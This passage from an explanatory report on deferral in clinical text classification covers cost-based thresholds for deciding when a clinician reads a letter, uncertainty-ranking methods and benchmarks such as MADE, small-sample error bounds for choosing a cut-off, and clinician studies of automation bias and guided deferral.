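The alternative is to weigh the harms, as with the action threshold. Suppose a clinician can read a letter quickly and then correctly file it or start a full review, at half the cost of a needless review. Count a needless review as 1 and a missed reaction as 9. For a letter with probability $p$, filing it unread has an expected cost of $9p$, reviewing it without a first reading costs $1-p$, and the quick reading costs 0.5. Reading is cheapest when

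$$9p > 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad 1-p > 0.5,$$

that is, when $p$ is between 0.056 and 0.50.

The model's original probability for the low group, 0.05, is just below this range, so the clinic files those 50 letters and misses 4 reactions, at a cost of 36. Reading the middle group costs 10, and the three needless reviews in the high group cost 3. The total is 49, more than the 40 it would cost to read all 80 letters. With the corrected probability of 0.08, the low group also goes to the clinician, and the total falls to 38. Correcting this one probability saves 11 units, even though the order of the letters by probability of a reaction stays the same.

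The calculation also shows which letters count as uncertain. The clinic's harms are so unequal that a clinician needs to read a letter with a probability of 0.06 but not one at 0.55. Strong and colleagues, like most researchers, instead defer the cases closest to 0.5.

### Uncertainty methods on medical texts

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, using a measure that also runs from 0 for random deferral to 1 for an oracle. Results varied little between training runs on the large hospital datasets, but on the mental-health datasets, which have only 190 to 557 texts, they varied so much that many methods could not be distinguished from random deferral.

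Even those wide spreads are too narrow as margins of error, because they reflect only differences between five training seeds and not the chance selection of texts for a small test set. On a dataset of outpatient records, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested one model and report no spread. A clinic's 240 letters are more like the small mental-health datasets, so a published ranking of methods on large hospital data gives the clinic little reason to prefer one method over another.

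MADE, the benchmark of device incident reports, is large enough to show differences between kinds of model. Agarwal and colleagues built it from reports published by the US Food and Drug Administration. The training set has 298,825 reports, all from before 2024. The team tested more than 20 models on 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025, measuring correctness by how much the predicted labels for a report overlapped with the true ones. New reports keep appearing, so later models can be tested on texts that were not available when they were trained.

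| Kind of model | Median PRR | Standard deviation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to write the labels as text | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned with an output layer | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Prompted, without reasoning | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Prompted, with reasoning | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuned models gave more consistent results. Among prompted models without reasoning, the PRR ranged from 0.20 to 0.60, so results could be very good or bad depending on the model.

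Reasoning improved the answers but worsened the ranking of errors. It raised the largest Qwen3 model's F1 score from 0.44 to 0.49 but lowered its PRR from 0.56 to 0.34. One likely cause is that the model chooses its labels while reasoning, so it then assigns probabilities near 1 to the tokens of its final answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The same model had the study's best positive-class ECE, which ignores negative cases. This is one more reason not to use positive-class ECE to choose a model for deferral. GPT-5 tied for the best F1 score, but Agarwal and colleagues could not measure its uncertainty because OpenAI doesn't provide its token probabilities.

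Stated confidence was useless for ranking, with a PRR of 0.00 and 0.01 in the two models tested. Combining it with agreement between samples gave 0.36 and 0.28, well below the 0.57 and 0.51 from agreement alone.

These results only partly apply to the clinic. The fine-tuned models were trained on nearly two thousand times as many texts as the clinic's 160. In this benchmark, nothing flagged the labels that a prompted model missed, because those labels had no probability. A yes-or-no prompt avoids that problem because the model has to answer "no" explicitly, and that answer has a probability.

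Asking a model to decide when to abstain is also unreliable. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) tested models on psychiatric diagnosis with a prompt that allowed them to abstain. Most models still gave a diagnosis in more than 60% of the cases that experts considered to have too little information. Mistral-3.1-24B did so less often, but it abstained on nearly 60% of the cases with enough information.

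### Samples that agree on wrong answers

*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested six open-weight models with seven to eight billion parameters on three benchmarks. These are 300 synthetic descriptions of mouth lesions, 669 published case reports in seven categories, and a set of symptom descriptions matched to six diagnoses. One baseline runs the same prompt repeatedly and measures how much the answers vary.

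This baseline had an average ECE of 0.070 on the lesions and 0.187 on the case reports, lower than two of the three versions of Sharma and colleagues' method, though 0.187 is still high. On the case reports, its AUROC for errors was 0.584, compared with 0.760 for token probabilities. Deferring a fifth of the cases reduced its error rate only from 23.3% to 21.1%, whereas an oracle would have reduced it to about 4%.

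The sampling temperature may explain part of this. The main experiments used 0.2, which turns odds of 3.6 to 1 between two answers into about 600 to 1, so repeated answers would nearly always agree even when the model's original probability for the other answer was above 20%.

Sharma and colleagues' alternative has the model write text to fit each possible answer. For clinic letters, the model would invent some that report a reaction and others that don't. An embedding model turns these and the real letter into vectors. The method starts with many candidate answers, in proportions the user can set, such as 20% "reaction". It keeps the candidates whose invented letters are close to the real one, then repeats this with a stricter limit on the distance. The share of "reaction" answers among the remaining candidates is the probability that the real letter reports a reaction.

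On the case reports, the main version had an average accuracy of 96.0% and an AUROC for errors of 0.923. It also recovered when the team put 71% of the starting weight on a wrong diagnosis for the mouth lesions, with the average probability of the right diagnosis rising from 0.14 to 0.94. The main version takes 15 to 25 seconds of computing per patient, although a faster version trained to imitate it needs a fraction of a second.

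Much of the benefit may come from the embeddings. Sharma and colleagues checked this with a much simpler classifier, which compares a case with the average vector of each category and corrects its confidence by temperature scaling. They fitted the temperature on a fifth of the case reports and tested on the rest, with one language model:

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, temperature-scaled | 0.0145 | 0.054 | 0.950 |
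| Simulation method, uncorrected | 0.0166 | 0.068 | 0.922 |

The difference in ECE is too small to matter with about 535 test cases, but the simple classifier also has the better Brier score and AUROC. With the same temperature scaling, however, the faster version of Sharma and colleagues' method had a higher accuracy than the simple classifier (98.3% against 96.4%) and a lower Brier score (0.031 against 0.054). They acknowledge that their method does not clearly beat the simple classifier on ECE, and they recommend the classifier as a standard baseline. They also describe a fine-tuned encoder with recalibration as a strong and cheaper choice where labelled data are plentiful. The uncorrected version of their method needs no labelled cases for recalibration, which matters most for a new or rare set of diagnoses. A clinic with 240 labelled letters should still try the simple classifier first,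 because it is much easier to set up.

Neither approach detects errors that the model makes with high confidence. All of the main version's errors on the mouth lesions were cancers classified as mucoceles, which are harmless swellings, and it gave these wrong answers an average probability of 0.889. A cut-off on uncertainty would have left most of these cancers unreviewed by a clinician.

### Choosing the cut-off on few letters

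A clinic that plans to leave letters unread will want to state how often the model is wrong about them. If it leaves letters unread when their corrected confidence is at least 0.90, those letters are the low group, where 4 of 50 answers are wrong. The 95% interval for that 8% error rate is 3% to 19%, so the clinic can't promise a rate below 10%. If cross-validation on all 240 letters gave the same rate, with 12 errors among 150 letters at or above that threshold, the interval would still be about 5% to 13%.

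A stricter limit on the error rate takes more letters to verify. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, the clinic would need 59 kept letters with no errors.

The clinic should choose the cut-off within the inner part of nested cross-validation, as it would any other setting, and measure the error rate on the outer folds. Once the system is in use, errors in the letters not passed to a clinician will go unnoticed unless somebody reads a random sample of those letters.

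### What clinicians do with deferred cases

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure in hospital. Each clinician judged nine written cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, one group saw all of the model's predictions. For the other group, a message that the model was deferring to them replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

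For the conditions with wrong predictions, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions. Hiding the predictions restored some of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the deferral message failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Tiredness could have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first, but some clinicians may also have taken the message as a sign that nothing was wrong. For the clinic, whose most serious error is a missed reaction, this could cancel much of the benefit of deferral.

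Strong and colleagues built a system, which they call guided deferral, that passes an uncertain case to a clinician together with the model's probability and its main reason for and against the finding. Their dataset had 100 spinal MRI reports, each with 18 yes-or-no questions about narrowing of the spine, and about 95% of the answers were negative. In a pilot study, 20 biomedical researchers who were not spine specialists answered the 30 questions that the model was least certain about. Those whose answer to a question differed from the model's then saw the guidance and could change their answer.

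All 20 participants became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change an answer when the model was right than when it was wrong. Answering first may have protected them from the overreliance that Jabbour and colleagues observed in clinicians who saw the prediction before deciding. However, the pilot had no group that took a second look without guidance, and specialists would have had less to gain. The clinic could easily adopt this order by having the clinician read a deferred letter and record a decision before seeing the model's probability.
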